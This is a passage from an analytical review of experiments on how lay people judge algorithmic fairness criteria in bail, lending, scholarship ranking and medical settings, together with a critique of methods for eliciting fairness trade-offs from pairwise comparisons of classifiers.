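People may have counted flags only because error rates were harder to calculate. The best check on this was a second interface that calculated the disparities for them. Participants explained each choice with two menus. In one, they selected whether the discrimination concerned race, gender or both, and the other showed the disparities on all four criteria. If the difficulty of calculating error rates had been the only reason, matches with demographic parity should have become less common.

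With the rates displayed, the procedure still matched 17 of 20 people (85%) with demographic parity in the crime scenario. In the cancer scenario it matched only 9 of 20 (45%), compared with 73% in the main experiment. The researchers describe the result as a majority in both scenarios, but 9 of 20 is less than half. With so few people, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 62% to 97% for crime and 23% to 68% for cancer. Difficulty with arithmetic therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole result for crime, but it may explain a good part of the result for cancer. The displayed rates were also still calculated from the outcomes of a small number of people.

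### Principles missing from the list

*Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders* criticises this experiment, among others, for always trying to fit people's answers to a traditional fairness criterion. Srivastava and colleagues say they assumed that one or more existing criteria represent human judgment well, at least in their simplified setting.

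A high probability for one candidate does not test that assumption, as an example in *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* shows. Suppose one theory is that a coin lands heads 10% of the time, and the other is that the chance is below 10%, with every value equally likely. If the coin lands heads 20 times in a row, the evidence favours the first theory by 21 to 1, even though it describes the coin very badly.

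If the right principle is missing from the candidates, the probabilities can still concentrate on wrong ones. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* tested this in neuroscience by generating data from a known model of brain wiring and then removing that model from the candidates. The probability concentrated on one or two of the remaining models, usually those most similar to the missing one. Almost all the models that received no probability were very different from the true one. By analogy, the fairness experiment may give better grounds for doubting that people were using false discovery rates than for concluding that they endorse demographic parity.

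The experiment without demographic parity shows how much a person's match depends on which criteria are on the list. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the large number of unmatched people supports their original finding, and it does suggest that demographic parity described many people's answers better than the other candidates could. But the procedure still matched half of the people in the crime scenario with another criterion. In the main experiment, it had matched 80% with demographic parity. If the two samples were alike and the change of interface made no difference, at least 30% of people would have matched demographic parity when it was available and another criterion when it wasn't, and the second match would have looked just as certain as the first.

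Several other principles could produce answers that resemble demographic parity. For example, someone might object when an algorithm flags black people more often than white people, but not when it does the reverse. The inequality index ignores which group is worse off, so the procedure cannot represent this view. In the loan experiments of Saxena and colleagues, people cared which applicant would gain from an unequal split, which suggests that some people may hold such a view.

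People may also care about facts that the display left out. One participant wanted to know the defendants' age and education. *Effort-aware Fairness* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that people judging fairness between individuals paid more attention to how someone's record had changed over time than to its total. A participant who cares about effort cannot judge it from a display of only race, gender, predictions and outcomes, and may count flags instead.

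### When merit is visible

Other researchers have used displayed outcomes to study admissions and rankings. *The FairCeptron* (Ahnert, Smirnov and colleagues, 2021) describes open software that generates scenarios and compares people's ratings with fairness measures, and reports a trial of it on university admissions. *Balancing Act* (Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment in which 480 people rated how fairly a committee had ranked students for merit scholarships.

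Each ranking had eight students from two groups, with awards falling from $8,000 for the first student to $1,000 for the last. Participants saw the students' grades and the total amount each group received. The researchers added the totals because some pilot participants had calculated them by hand. The groups were black and white in some conditions and "purple" and "yellow" in others.

The researchers wanted to know which of two metrics best matched people's ratings. Both metrics extend demographic parity to rankings:

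- Attribute Rank Parity (ARP) considers every pair of students from different groups and compares how often each group's member ranks higher. It is 0 if each group wins equally often and 1 if one group ranks entirely above the other.
- Normalized Discounted Cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL) compares the mix of groups among the top one, top two, top three and so on with the mix among all eight students. It gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and 0 is again the fairest value.

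Participants mostly preferred rankings that followed the grades. The clearest evidence comes from a ranking that put all six members of one group above both members of the other. The metrics ARP and NDKL depend only on the order of the groups, so their values for this ranking were 1.00 and 0.37 whichever students had the better grades. Depending on the condition, 62.5% to 92.5% of participants rated the ranking as fair when the two students at the bottom had the lowest grades, compared with a reported 0% to 12.5% when those two had the highest grades.

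People also liked the grade order when it had the worst possible value on both metrics, but they gave low ratings to rankings with an ARP of 0 that differed substantially from the grade order. With groups of six and two, between 5% and 42.5% of participants rated such rankings as fair.

Race had a smaller effect. When grades varied widely and the ranking placed the six students with the highest grades first, 92.5% of participants rated it fair if those six were black and 70% if they were white. As in the loan experiments, some people seem to have cared which group benefited, which neither metric takes into account.

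Alkhathlan and colleagues report that people generally preferred rankings that were fair by NDKL to those fair by ARP. The evidence is less clear, partly because the published counts are inconsistent. For groups of six and two, they report in one passage that 35 of 40 comparisons favoured NDKL and in another that 40 of 64 did. They attribute the preference in these conditions mainly to the NDKL rankings staying closer to the grades.

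A procedure that considered only the two metrics could therefore have matched many of these people with NDKL, although they were following the grades. The researchers could detect this because they also measured how far each ranking departed from the grade order. Srivastava and colleagues had no comparable measure, and their display showed no grades or other signs of merit apart from the outcomes.

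The participants' comments also show that equal totals don't necessarily satisfy people worried about group discrimination. One person noticed that "in the aggregate each group was awarded an equal amount", but still accused the committee of prejudice against purple students.

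## Experiments that ask people to choose between group-level properties

Researchers can ask people about group rates directly instead of inferring a criterion from their judgments about individuals. Participants see two systems described by their group rates and say which is fairer or which they would choose. The meaning of their answers still depends on which rates they see and how the options combine them.

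### Choices about bail

The bail study by Harrison and colleagues tested four properties that people might want a model to have: equal accuracy, equal false positive rates, equal outcomes and not using race. Equal outcomes meant granting bail to the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. Each of 502 online workers in the United States saw one of the six possible pairs of properties, presented as two models that each had one property and lacked the other. The unequal rates were worse for white defendants in half of the conditions and for African-American defendants in the other half.

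| Property | Unequal version (disadvantaged group, other group) | Equal version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53%, 79% | 61% |
| Defendants granted bail | 41%, 65% | 53% |
| Defendants mistakenly denied bail | 45%, 24% | 35% |
| Race | Model uses it | Model does not use it |

The researchers took some of these rates from ProPublica's COMPAS data and made up the rest. Participants rated each model separately for fairness, bias and usefulness. They then saw the two models side by side and said which they would choose, on a scale from "definitely" one to "definitely" the other.

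Participants showed a significant preference in only three of the twelve conditions, each time for equal false positive rates.

| Alternative to equal false positive rates | Disadvantaged group | Chose equal false positive rates | Chose the alternative | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | White | 53.7% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Equal accuracy | African-American | 56.8% | 18.2% | 25.0% |
| Equal outcomes | White | 47.4% | 15.8% | 36.8% |

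The percentages imply about 40 people per condition, although the paper reports roughly 20. Either way, the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for the 53.7%, for example, runs from about 38% to 69%. In the other nine conditions, at least 24.4% of participants favoured each side. When African-American defendants were worse off, participants did not significantly prefer equal false positive rates to equal outcomes. But responses to the two versions of that choice did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't establish that the race of the disadvantaged group mattered.

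In about a third of the written reasons (34.1%), participants said that equality in the chosen property made a model fairer or less biased. One participant chose equal outcomes because the "probability of bail is consistent across race". Reasons like this are better evidence that people endorse a criterion than a match an analyst later finds between their judgments and the criterion, because the participant cites the equal rate as a reason.

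Some participants may also have preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy simply because they wanted fewer mistakes. If the two groups are the same size, the displayed rates imply that the model with equal false positive rates is right 66% of the time overall, compared with 61% for the model with equal accuracy. The first model is more accurate overall unless the disadvantaged group makes up more than about 69% of defendants.

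Participants may also have thought that unequal accuracy did defendants no harm. Among people who would come to trial, the model with equal false positive rates is right 65% of the time in both groups. Its overall accuracy, which also counts people who would miss their trial, is 53% in one group and 79% in the other. The model must therefore be right about at most 53% of the no-shows in the first group and at least 79% of those in the second. The first group thus gets a higher rate of mistaken releases (false negatives), which may endanger the public but do those defendants no wrong. Participants never saw the false negative rates, which differ by at least 26 percentage points, so choosing this model doesn't reveal what they would think of that gap.

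### Unbiased models that people call unfair

The six pairs have two models each, and each pair has two versions that differ in who was worse off, which makes 24 models. Participants leaned significantly towards calling 16 of them unbiased but only one fair. That model ignored race and granted bail to a larger share of African-American than white defendants, and 80.6% of participants rated it mostly or completely fair. When the same kind of model favoured white defendants, 51.2% rated it that way, although this difference was not statistically significant.

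39.0% of participants rated at least one model low on both bias and fairness. One of them thought a model was unbiased because it mistakenly denied bail "equally across both Whites and African Americans", but added that 35% "still seems like a high error rate". This participant's idea of fairness included how high the error rate was, which group fairness criteria don't measure.

In eight of the twelve conditions, participants significantly preferred a human judge to either model (58.3% to 80.5% chose the judge). No condition produced a significant preference for a model. Even among people who thought both of their models unbiased, about half chose the judge. Of the reasons they gave, 76.7% mentioned a judge's ability to decide case by case, which fits the view that fairness is owed to individuals. But a judge's decisions also have false positive rates, which participants did not see, so they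 were comparing known disparities with unknown ones. Harrison and colleagues warn that a survey that offers only models is unlikely to elicit true preferences.

### Whether the options had to conflict

Neither impossibility theorem implies that the two properties in any of the six pairs must conflict, although the researchers meant the pairs to represent hard trade-offs. Suppose 40% of one group and 50% of another would miss their trial, and a model flags the people it expects to miss it. Each row of this table describes a model that has two of the properties.

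| Properties that hold together | Rates shared by both groups | Rates that differ (40% group, 50% group) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy and equal false positive rates | Accuracy 80%, false positive rate 20%, false negative rate 20% | Share flagged: 44%, 50% |
| Equal false positive rates and equal outcomes | False positive rate 20%, share flagged 40% | False negative rate: 30%, 40% |
| Equal accuracy and equal outcomes | Accuracy 75%, share flagged 45% | False positive rate: 25%, 20%; false negative rate: 25%, 30% |

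The first combination is possible whatever the base rates are. A model that misjudges 20% of the people who would come to trial and 20% of those who would not is right 80% of the time, regardless of the proportion of each.

Having all three properties at once is much harder. Let p be a group's base rate, f the share of the group that the model flags and e the share it gets wrong. If w is the share it flags wrongly and m the share it misses, then w + m = e and w − m = f − p. Hence

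w = (e + f − p)/2,

and the false positive rate is w/(1 − p). With the same e and f in both groups but different base rates, the false positive rates are equal only if e + f = 1, which makes them exactly 50%. A real conflict therefore exists among the three properties, but each participant saw only two.

Ignoring race conflicts with equality only in some populations. The three-priors rule ignores group membership, and it satisfies every criterion when each group has 50 people with long records. When one group has 60 such people and the other has 30, a rule based only on whether a record is long or short can flag equal shares of each group only by flagging long and short records equally often, which would make it useless. A designer who wants equal outcomes here has to treat the groups differently or find better information.

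Even when two properties are compatible, achieving both may reduce accuracy, and a developer may find no acceptable model that has both. But a participant who wanted both could not say so. One who chose equal false positive rates might still think unequal accuracy is unfair. Her choice shows that she prefers one combination of displayed rates to another, but not whether she considers either property a requirement, how large a gap she would tolerate, or where she would rank a criterion that neither model represents.

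Harrison and colleagues understood COMPAS to equalise accuracy, and they suggest that the preference for equal false positive rates over equal accuracy may partly explain the controversy about the tool. However, Northpointe defended COMPAS on the basis of predictive parity, one of the criteria this experiment left out, so we can't tell from these answers which side of the dispute participants would have taken.

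### Showing rates or showing people

These results fit poorly with those of Srivastava and colleagues, who matched most of their participants with demographic parity. In the bail study, participants never significantly preferred equal outcomes to any alternative.

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the earlier experiment never included demographic parity and equal false positive rates together as candidates, so participants could not have shown a preference between them. A person could consistently prefer equal false positive rates to demographic parity, and demographic parity to everything else on the list.

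Both studies, however, compared demographic parity with accuracy parity. Participants clearly favored demographic parity in the earlier study's crime scenario, but those in the bail study showed no significant preference between the two.

Harrison and colleagues suspect that the display affected the results, because their bar charts stated each rate and participants did not have to count. The display may be part of the explanation, but most participants' choices in the crime scenario still matched demographic parity when the interface calculated the disparities for them.

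A third study suggests that showing participants individual applicants is not enough to make demographic parity their favourite criterion. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, asked 837 online workers to make 20 comparisons between two job-matching models. Each comparison showed ten applicants with their race, expertise, actual hiring result and both models' predictions. The researchers estimated the weight each participant gave to seven measures, then sorted them into five clusters. Only one cluster tended to prioritise demographic parity, measured as the ratio between black and white applicants' rates of favourable predictions.

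This evidence is fairly weak. Twenty choices are very few for estimating seven weights. The published formula also assumes that value changes linearly with the ratio, so it treats a rise from 0.8 to 1 as worth the same to a person as a rise from 1 to 1.2. It therefore cannot represent someone who wants the two rates to be equal.

The wording of the question may matter more than the display. Srivastava and colleagues asked which of two equally accurate algorithms was more discriminatory, a question that draws attention to how an algorithm treats different groups. Yokota and Nakao asked which model was better, and the bail study asked which one people would choose. Those questions prompt people to consider every kind of mistake. None of the three studies varied the display and the question separately, so they can't show how much each contributed.

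### Equal errors or fewer errors

In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) varied several rates at once to estimate how much people care about equality compared with other things. A choice between two fixed models can't measure this. Their sample of 9,030 American adults closely matched the population in age, gender, race, income, education and region. Each respondent compared ten pairs of decision-makers, which were either human or algorithmic. About half considered release before trial, and the others considered bank loans.

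For each decision-maker, respondents saw a rate of crime or loan default and two false positive rates, one for white people and one for minorities. A false positive was a low-risk person whom the decision-maker held in jail or refused a loan. A computer drew every rate at random, from 10% to 50% for pretrial release and from 0% to 10% for loans. The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between the two false positive rates. The table shows how one extra percentage point in each measure changed the chance that respondents would choose a decision-maker.

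| One extra percentage point in | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | −1.1 points | −4.3 points |
| Minority false positive rate | −0.8 points | −3.6 points |
| White false positive rate | −0.6 points | −2.6 points |
| Gap between the false positive rates | −0.2 points | −0.8 points |

The effects are larger for loans partly because one point was a tenth of the range there, compared with a fortieth for pretrial release.

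In the pretrial scenario, closing a 20-point gap between the groups' false positive rates mattered about as much to respondents as cutting both rates by three points. Their choices therefore depend heavily on how a gap closes. For example, if one judge wrongly jails 20% of low-risk white defendants and 40% of low-risk minority defendants, and another wrongly jails 35% of each, the second judge gains about four points of support from the smaller gap and four from the lower minority rate, but loses nine from the higher white rate. By these estimates, respondents would split almost evenly between the two, although only the second judge has equal false positive rates.

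The extra weight on minority errors was especially large among Democrats and nonwhite respondents, and it disappeared among Republicans. A measure of the gap alone does not capture this extra weight, because it ignores which group is worse off.

Respondents saw both false positive rates but had to subtract one from the other to find the gap, and some may not have done so. The gap mattered about equally to fast and slow respondents, and to people with and without a college degree. That makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but only an experiment that displayed the gap could rule it out.

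After the ten comparisons, Bansak and Paulson asked people to rank three goals. The table shows the share who put each goal first.

| Most important goal | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Low crime or default rate | 54% | 58% |
| Equal false positive rates across groups | 26% | 24% |
| Low false positive rates | 20% | 18% |

More people ranked equal false positive rates first than ranked low false positive rates first, but their choices had depended more on how high the rates were than on the gap between groups. The researchers suggest that people may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may have given the answer they thought socially acceptable. The two questions also differ in content, since a person can sincerely regard equal false positive rates as the most important goal and still reject a particular way of reaching it, such as jailing more low-risk white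 defendants. The same person can therefore answer direct questions differently depending on whether they concern a principle or a set of numbers.

The random design is also limited because the computer drew the rates independently. One decision-maker was therefore sometimes better on every rate, and respondents never faced the constraints that connect these rates in a real population.

The survey displayed the same range of rates for human and algorithmic decision-makers, but when respondents compared one of each, they were 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose the human for pretrial release and 4.3 points more likely for loans. The missing rates for judges in the bail study are therefore unlikely to fully explain why people there preferred judges.

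### What people will pay for equal impact

Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, tested how much accuracy people would give up for equality. They described two kinds of algorithm. An "equal treatment" algorithm leaves out characteristics such as race and sex, but its mistakes affect some groups more than others. An "equal impact" algorithm makes adjustments so that groups fare equally, but is less accurate.

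In the first experiment, 1,975 American adults each made 12 choices about lending, insurance and healthcare. They chose equal impact 53.5% of the time overall. They chose it 65% of the time when it lowered accuracy by five percentage points, 56% at ten points and 39% at twenty. The share also rose with the size of the disparity in the alternative, from 47% for the smallest to 61% for the largest.

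The descriptions of disparity were vague. Participants might read that "women are 20% more likely to be misclassified than men", which strictly describes unequal accuracy and could mean wrongful refusals, wrongful approvals or both.

A second experiment, with 594 people, was clearer. In one version, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly refused loans to 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the equal impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in both groups. Equal impact here is much the same kind of equality as in the studies of bail and judges, since it concerns people who are wrongly denied a good outcome. Wrongful refusals count as false positives if the tool predicts default and as false negatives if it predicts repayment.

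| Accuracy lost under equal impact | Estimated chance of choosing equal impact |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 83% |
| 5 points | 68% |
| 10 points | 38% |
| 15 points | 15% |

The chance of choosing equal impact also rose with the size of the gap it would remove, from 29% for a gap of four points to 50% for ten and 73% for twenty. Every participant faced each level of accuracy loss, so many of the same people must have changed their choice as the loss grew. They apparently thought equality was worth some loss of accuracy but did not consider it a condition of any fair system, or they would have kept choosing it.

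Choices differed greatly by political affiliation. In the first experiment, the estimated chance of choosing equal impact was 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans. But the loss of accuracy mattered to both parties. Democrats preferred equal treatment when equal impact reduced accuracy by twenty points, and Republicans were evenly split when it reduced accuracy by five.

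A person in these experiments might choose equal treatment because she wants accurate predictions, or because she objects to any adjustment for sex or race. The researchers also decided how much accuracy people would have to give up for a more equal algorithm, and the impossibility theorems don't imply any such loss. Adding a requirement can't make the most accurate possible rule more accurate, but an algorithm that ignores sex is already restricted. If sex carried useful information, an algorithm that used it could be both more equal and more accurate.

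In the version with 5% and 25% wrongful refusals, if there are as many qualified men as qualified women, the average is 15%, the same as under equal impact. The lost accuracy would then come entirely from extra loans to people who default. Participants were in effect weighing the bank's losses against how wrongful refusals were divided between men and women. They might have answered differently if equality had required refusing more qualified people.

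### Serious mistakes and preferred criteria

One theory is that people decide which mistake does the most harm and favour the criterion under which each group suffers it equally often. Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024), in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, tested this with 213 participants, about half of them white. Each considered one of three systems: a tool that predicts which patients need intensive care, face recognition that gives staff access to medical devices, or fraud detection for online rent payments.

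Participants saw charts adapted from the bail study and first chose between a model with equal false discovery rates and one with equal outcomes. They then compared the model they preferred with one that had equal false omission rates. When base rates differ, a model can satisfy any two of these criteria but not all three, because the share of a group that is flagged and the group's two error rates together determine its base rate.

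Participants also rated the harm of each kind of mistake as low, medium or high, which the researchers scored from 0 to 2. Wrongly predicting that a patient did not need intensive care averaged 1.89, compared with 1.06 for wrongly predicting that a patient did. For face recognition, participants rated letting in the wrong person as more harmful (1.74) than shutting out a member of staff (1.09).

These ratings were almost unrelated to the criteria people chose. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.08 across the three systems, and none was statistically significant. Preferences between equal false discovery rates and equal outcomes also differed little from system to system. Judging from the published statistics, the correlations were based on about 118 people for the first choice and about 60 for each version of the second, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

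Haider and colleagues suggest that people may understand risks but not what a fairness measure implies, or that other considerations drive their preferences. The theory itself also has a problem, because someone who thinks that missing a critically ill patient is the worst mistake may mainly want it to happen less often. Similarly, Bansak and Paulson found that people cared more about the level of false positives than about the gap between groups.

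Equal false omission rates are also a poor way to share that danger equally. Suppose a hospital's tool predicts that 50 of 100 patients in one group do not need intensive care and is wrong about five of them. In another group of 100, it makes the same prediction for 80 patients and is wrong about eight. The false omission rate is 10% in both groups. But if 20 patients in the first group and 16 in the second need intensive care, the tool misses 25% of them in the first group and 50% in the second. A participant who wanted critically ill patients in both groups to face the same danger would have good reason to reject the model that the researchers expected her to choose.

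## Calculating a person's trade-off from comparisons of classifiers

Many participants in the experiments above would give up some accuracy for more equality, but only up to a limit. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, propose a way to calculate a person's limit. The person repeatedly compares two classifiers (systems that sort people into categories, such as likely and unlikely to reoffend) and says which is better, given each one's error rates for every group. From the answers, an algorithm calculates how much the person cares about each kind of error, about each gap in error rates between groups, and about the gaps compared with the errors.

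### A case with one unknown

Suppose a person judges classifiers by a loss, where lower is better:

loss = (1 − w) × error + w × gap.

Here "error" is the share of all predictions that are wrong, "gap" is the difference between two groups' false positive rates, and w is an unknown number between 0 and 1. Classifier 1 has 20% error and a 20-point gap, so its loss is 0.20 whatever w is. Classifier 2 has 26% error and a 5-point gap, so its loss is 0.26 − 0.21w. The two losses are equal when w = 0.06/0.21, or about 0.29. If she prefers classifier 2, her w must be higher than that.

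A second question can set an upper limit on her w. Classifier 3 has 35% error and a 5-point gap, which makes it exactly as good as classifier 1 when w = 0.5. If she prefers classifier 1 this time, her w lies between 0.29 and 0.5. Each further question can halve the range, so five more would narrow it to less than 0.01.

The ratio w/(1 − w) is easier to interpret than w because it is the number of points of extra error she would accept to close the gap by one point. After two questions, the researcher knows this number is between 0.4 and 1.

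We cannot calculate w from verdicts on single defendants, because the gap between groups doesn't change from one verdict to the next. A person with a w of 0.1 and another with a w of 0.6 might approve exactly the same individual flags but would choose differently between classifiers 1 and 2. The comparison has to trade error against the gap, because both people would choose a classifier that had less error and a smaller gap. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to considerations such as price and speed, makes the same point that we can't work out how much of one quantity a person would give up for another without questions that trade the two.

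### The full loss

For yes-or-no predictions and two groups, A and B, the loss that Hiranandani and colleagues use is

loss = (1 − λ) × (a₁ × FPR + a₂ × FNR) + λ × (b₁ × |FPR_A − FPR_B| + b₂ × |FNR_A − FNR_B|).

FPR and FNR without a letter are the false positive and false negative rates for everyone together. The weights a₁ and a₂ measure how bad each kind of error is, b₁ and b₂ measure how bad each gap is, and λ sets the balance between errors and gaps. No weight can be negative. Multiplying the loss by a constant does not change any preference, so the researchers fix the scale by requiring a₁² + a₂² = 1 and b₁² + b₂² = 1. The general version allows more outcomes and more groups, with separate weights for each pair of groups.

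The simpler loss above belongs to this family, because overall error is a weighted sum of the two error rates. But w and λ are on different scales. If 40% of people reoffend, for example, a w of 0.29 corresponds to a λ of 0.36. To compare such weights across studies, it is therefore better to use the exchange rates they imply.

### How the questions separate the weights

Changing one group's error rates usually changes both the overall errors and the gaps between groups, so a single answer depends on several weights at once. Because the loss uses the absolute values of the gaps, the effect of a change also reverses when one group's rate overtakes the other's. Hiranandani and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing questions from regions where the loss is linear in the rates.

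To find these regions, they consider every combination of false positive and false negative rates that some classifier could achieve for a group. These combinations form a convex region because a system that randomly applies one of two rules can reach any point on the line between the two rules' points. Every group's region includes the points for flagging everyone (100% and 0%), flagging nobody (0% and 100%) and tossing a fair coin (50% and 50%). If the available information helps at all to predict the outcome in each group, a circle around the coin-toss point fits inside every group's region. A researcher can then pick any point in the circle for each group separately. In the earlier example with 60 and 30 long records, the largest such circle has a radius of about 21 percentage points.

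The questions come in three stages:

1. Both groups have the same rates, so there are no gaps. The answers depend only on a₁ and a₂.
2. The classifier flags everyone in group B, while group A's rates vary within the circle. Wrongly flagging more people in group A now adds errors but brings its false positive rate closer to group B's. The algorithm then repeats the search with nobody in group B flagged. Together with the known values of a₁ and a₂, the two sets of answers determine b₁ and b₂.
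3. Group B's predictions come from a coin toss, and group A has error rates of 50% or more. The algorithm uses these comparisons to find λ.

In the first two stages, one point on the edge of the circle has the lowest loss, and its position gives the ratio between the weights. In stage 1, for example, someone who thinks both error rates matter equally will prefer the point where both are equally far below 50%. The algorithm marks five evenly spaced points on an arc, asks the person to compare each with its neighbour, and keeps the half of the arc that must contain the favourite. In stage 3, it searches through values of λ in the same way, by asking the person to compare the classifiers that would be best under each value.

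These questions are convenient for the algebra but less suitable for people to answer. In a bail study, participants in stage 2 would compare systems that detain every member of one group. In stage 3, they would compare two systems that do no better than a coin toss for anyone. Someone might reject both systems outright, or answer for reasons that would not matter in a choice between ordinary systems.

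### The number of questions and the effect of mistakes

Each search in the first two stages takes 16(q − 1) × log₂(π/2ε) questions, where q is the number of error rates per group and ε is how precisely the algorithm locates the favourite point. Finding λ takes another 4 × log₂(1/ε) questions. For two groups and yes-or-no predictions, with the ε of 0.001 used in the researchers' simulations, the total is about 550. The formula allows for four passes through the weights, but one pass is enough when there is only one ratio to find, as in this simplest case, which reduces the total to about 170.

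The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of unknown weights, which is efficient in theory. But with five groups and five possible outcomes, the formula gives about 68,000 questions, whereas Srivastava and colleagues asked each person at most 20.

The method also comes with a guarantee for people who make mistakes. It assumes that a person answers correctly whenever two losses differ by more than some margin, and may answer wrongly when they are closer. The error in a₁ and a₂ is then at most proportional to

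√q × (ε + √(margin/radius)).

The error that small mistakes can cause in the search is therefore bounded, but the bound is loose. With a margin of 0.01 and a radius of 0.2, the inner square root is 0.22, which is large for weights that cannot exceed 1. The bound for λ involves a further square root and exceeds 1 with the same figures, so it rules nothing out unless the constants that the theorem leaves unspecified are small. Actual errors may be much smaller than these bounds.

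*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) covers a different kind of mistake, which can occur on any question but becomes rarer as the difference between the options grows. Its algorithm asks each question repeatedly and uses the majority answer. This helps with random mistakes, but not when someone misreads a rate the same way every time.

Hiranandani and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated answers. They drew 100 random sets of weights for each combination of two to five groups and two to five outcomes, and the algorithm recovered weights close to the originals. They also used recovered weights to rank 100 classifiers on each of four real datasets. These rankings almost matched those from the true weights, and came closer than rankings from standard measures. But every simulated answer came from a loss function of the form the algorithm assumes,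 so these tests show only that it works when its assumptions hold.

### Criteria outside the family

The method assumes that each person has a stable loss. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) examines a similar assumption by fitting a separate model to each person's kidney allocation choices in each session. The method also assumes that people can read and compare error rates, and that their loss has the form above.

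That form covers equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equalized odds, but not predictive parity, which can fail even when both gaps in the loss are zero. For example, the adjusted rule described earlier has almost equal error rates in both groups but fails predictive parity.

Suppose a supporter of predictive parity chooses the three-priors rule over that rule because the three-priors rule satisfies her criterion. Its error is about 5 points lower, but its false positive gap is about 25 points larger. In the one-unknown version, her choice implies a w below 0.18, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that she cares little about fairness.

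Demographic parity and accuracy parity are also outside the family, even when base rates are equal. Suppose half of each group reoffends, and a classifier has a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 20% in group A, compared with 20% and 10% in group B. It satisfies demographic parity because it flags 55% of each group, but the loss still includes a ten-point gap in each error rate. If group B's rates were instead 20% and 30%, the classifier would satisfy accuracy parity, with 75% accuracy in both groups, but the loss would again include two ten-point gaps. The method therefore could not identify support for predictive parity or for demographic parity, which fitted most people's answers in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues.

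Some extensions cover more criteria. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018), which introduced the original method without groups, can handle ratios of the kind used in predictive values. The 2020 paper leaves handling such ratios for groups to future work. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) squares the gaps and allows them to offset one another. This version can represent demographic parity when base rates are equal, but it cannot represent predictive parity.

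The family also excludes some common attitudes. With two groups, the loss ignores which group is worse off, although Bansak and Paulson found that many people give extra weight to errors against minorities. The loss also cannot represent someone who tolerates any gap up to five points and rejects anything larger. Someone who treats equal error rates as an absolute requirement would have a λ of 1, which the guarantee excludes. A value between 0 and 1 describes a person who would accept some inequality in exchange for enough accuracy.

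### Tests with people

*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021), a doctoral thesis, reports a study in which ten people aged 25 to 28 compared systems for diagnosing cancer, using charts of how many patients out of 100 each system classified correctly and incorrectly. The algorithm chose each question based on earlier answers. The study then tested the resulting weights on 15 random comparisons. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes the same study as the first implementation of the method.

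The weights implied that missing a cancer was between 1.8 and 31 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the person, and between six and seven times as bad for six of the ten people. The weights correctly predicted 73% to 100% of each person's answers to the test questions, with an average of 91%.

The researchers acknowledge that they had no baseline, and a simple one would have done well. If a missed cancer is six times as bad as a false alarm, always choosing the system that misses fewer cancers gives the same answer as the weights on about 95% of random pairs. Most participants said in interviews that they had preferred systems with fewer missed cancers. The high match rates are therefore weak evidence that the exact weights were right.

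The study also had no groups, so it tested neither the weights on gaps nor λ. It measured only how bad people thought one type of error was compared with the other. Verdicts on individual patients can also reveal this if the patients' risks are known and vary enough. The evidence that the algorithm can recover a trade-off between accuracy and equality comes from simulations.

None of the ten participants could say with full confidence how many times worse a missed cancer was, and they found comparing systems easier. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney, 2020) proposes asking policymakers to rate the relative importance of goals such as demographic parity, equal error rates and profit on a scale from one to nine. The participants' uncertainty is a problem for this method, and even a confident rating would be ambiguous, because "three times as important"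 doesn't specify how many dollars of profit are worth one point of equality.

Yokota and Nakao estimated fairness weights from human choices, but many of their questions didn't require people to trade one kind of error for another. The two models gave different predictions for only two of the ten applicants, with the values assigned at random. So in about half of such questions, one model is correct for every applicant and the other makes two errors.

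In a poll reported in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), 144 Americans faced a clearer trade-off. They chose how a court should allocate transport vouchers when black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average, which made their rides more expensive. Only 19% chose the policy that minimised incarceration overall. The most popular policy gave vouchers to each group in proportion to its share of the population. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) shows how to turn such preferences into a policy with a formula that subtracts a penalty for unequal spending from the benefits of the rides. A respondent's choice from a range of policies limits how large that penalty could be for them, much as choosing between classifiers 1 and 2 limits w.

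## Whether stated preferences survive explanation, new information and revision

Questions about group rates supply the information that judgments of individual cases lack. But a person's answer is good evidence that she endorses a criterion only if she understood the criterion and would keep her answer after reflection. If she would choose differently after seeing the same rates in another chart, or after learning what the criterion requires, her first answer may be weak evidence of her convictions.

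### Understanding and agreement

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* tests whether people understand a criterion after reading a plain-language explanation. In the first of two online surveys, 147 people read a rule requiring demographic parity and answered nine questions about what it implied. One question was whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. It doesn't, because the most qualified applicants may not be spread across the groups in the proportions the rule requires. The average score was 6.2 out of 9.

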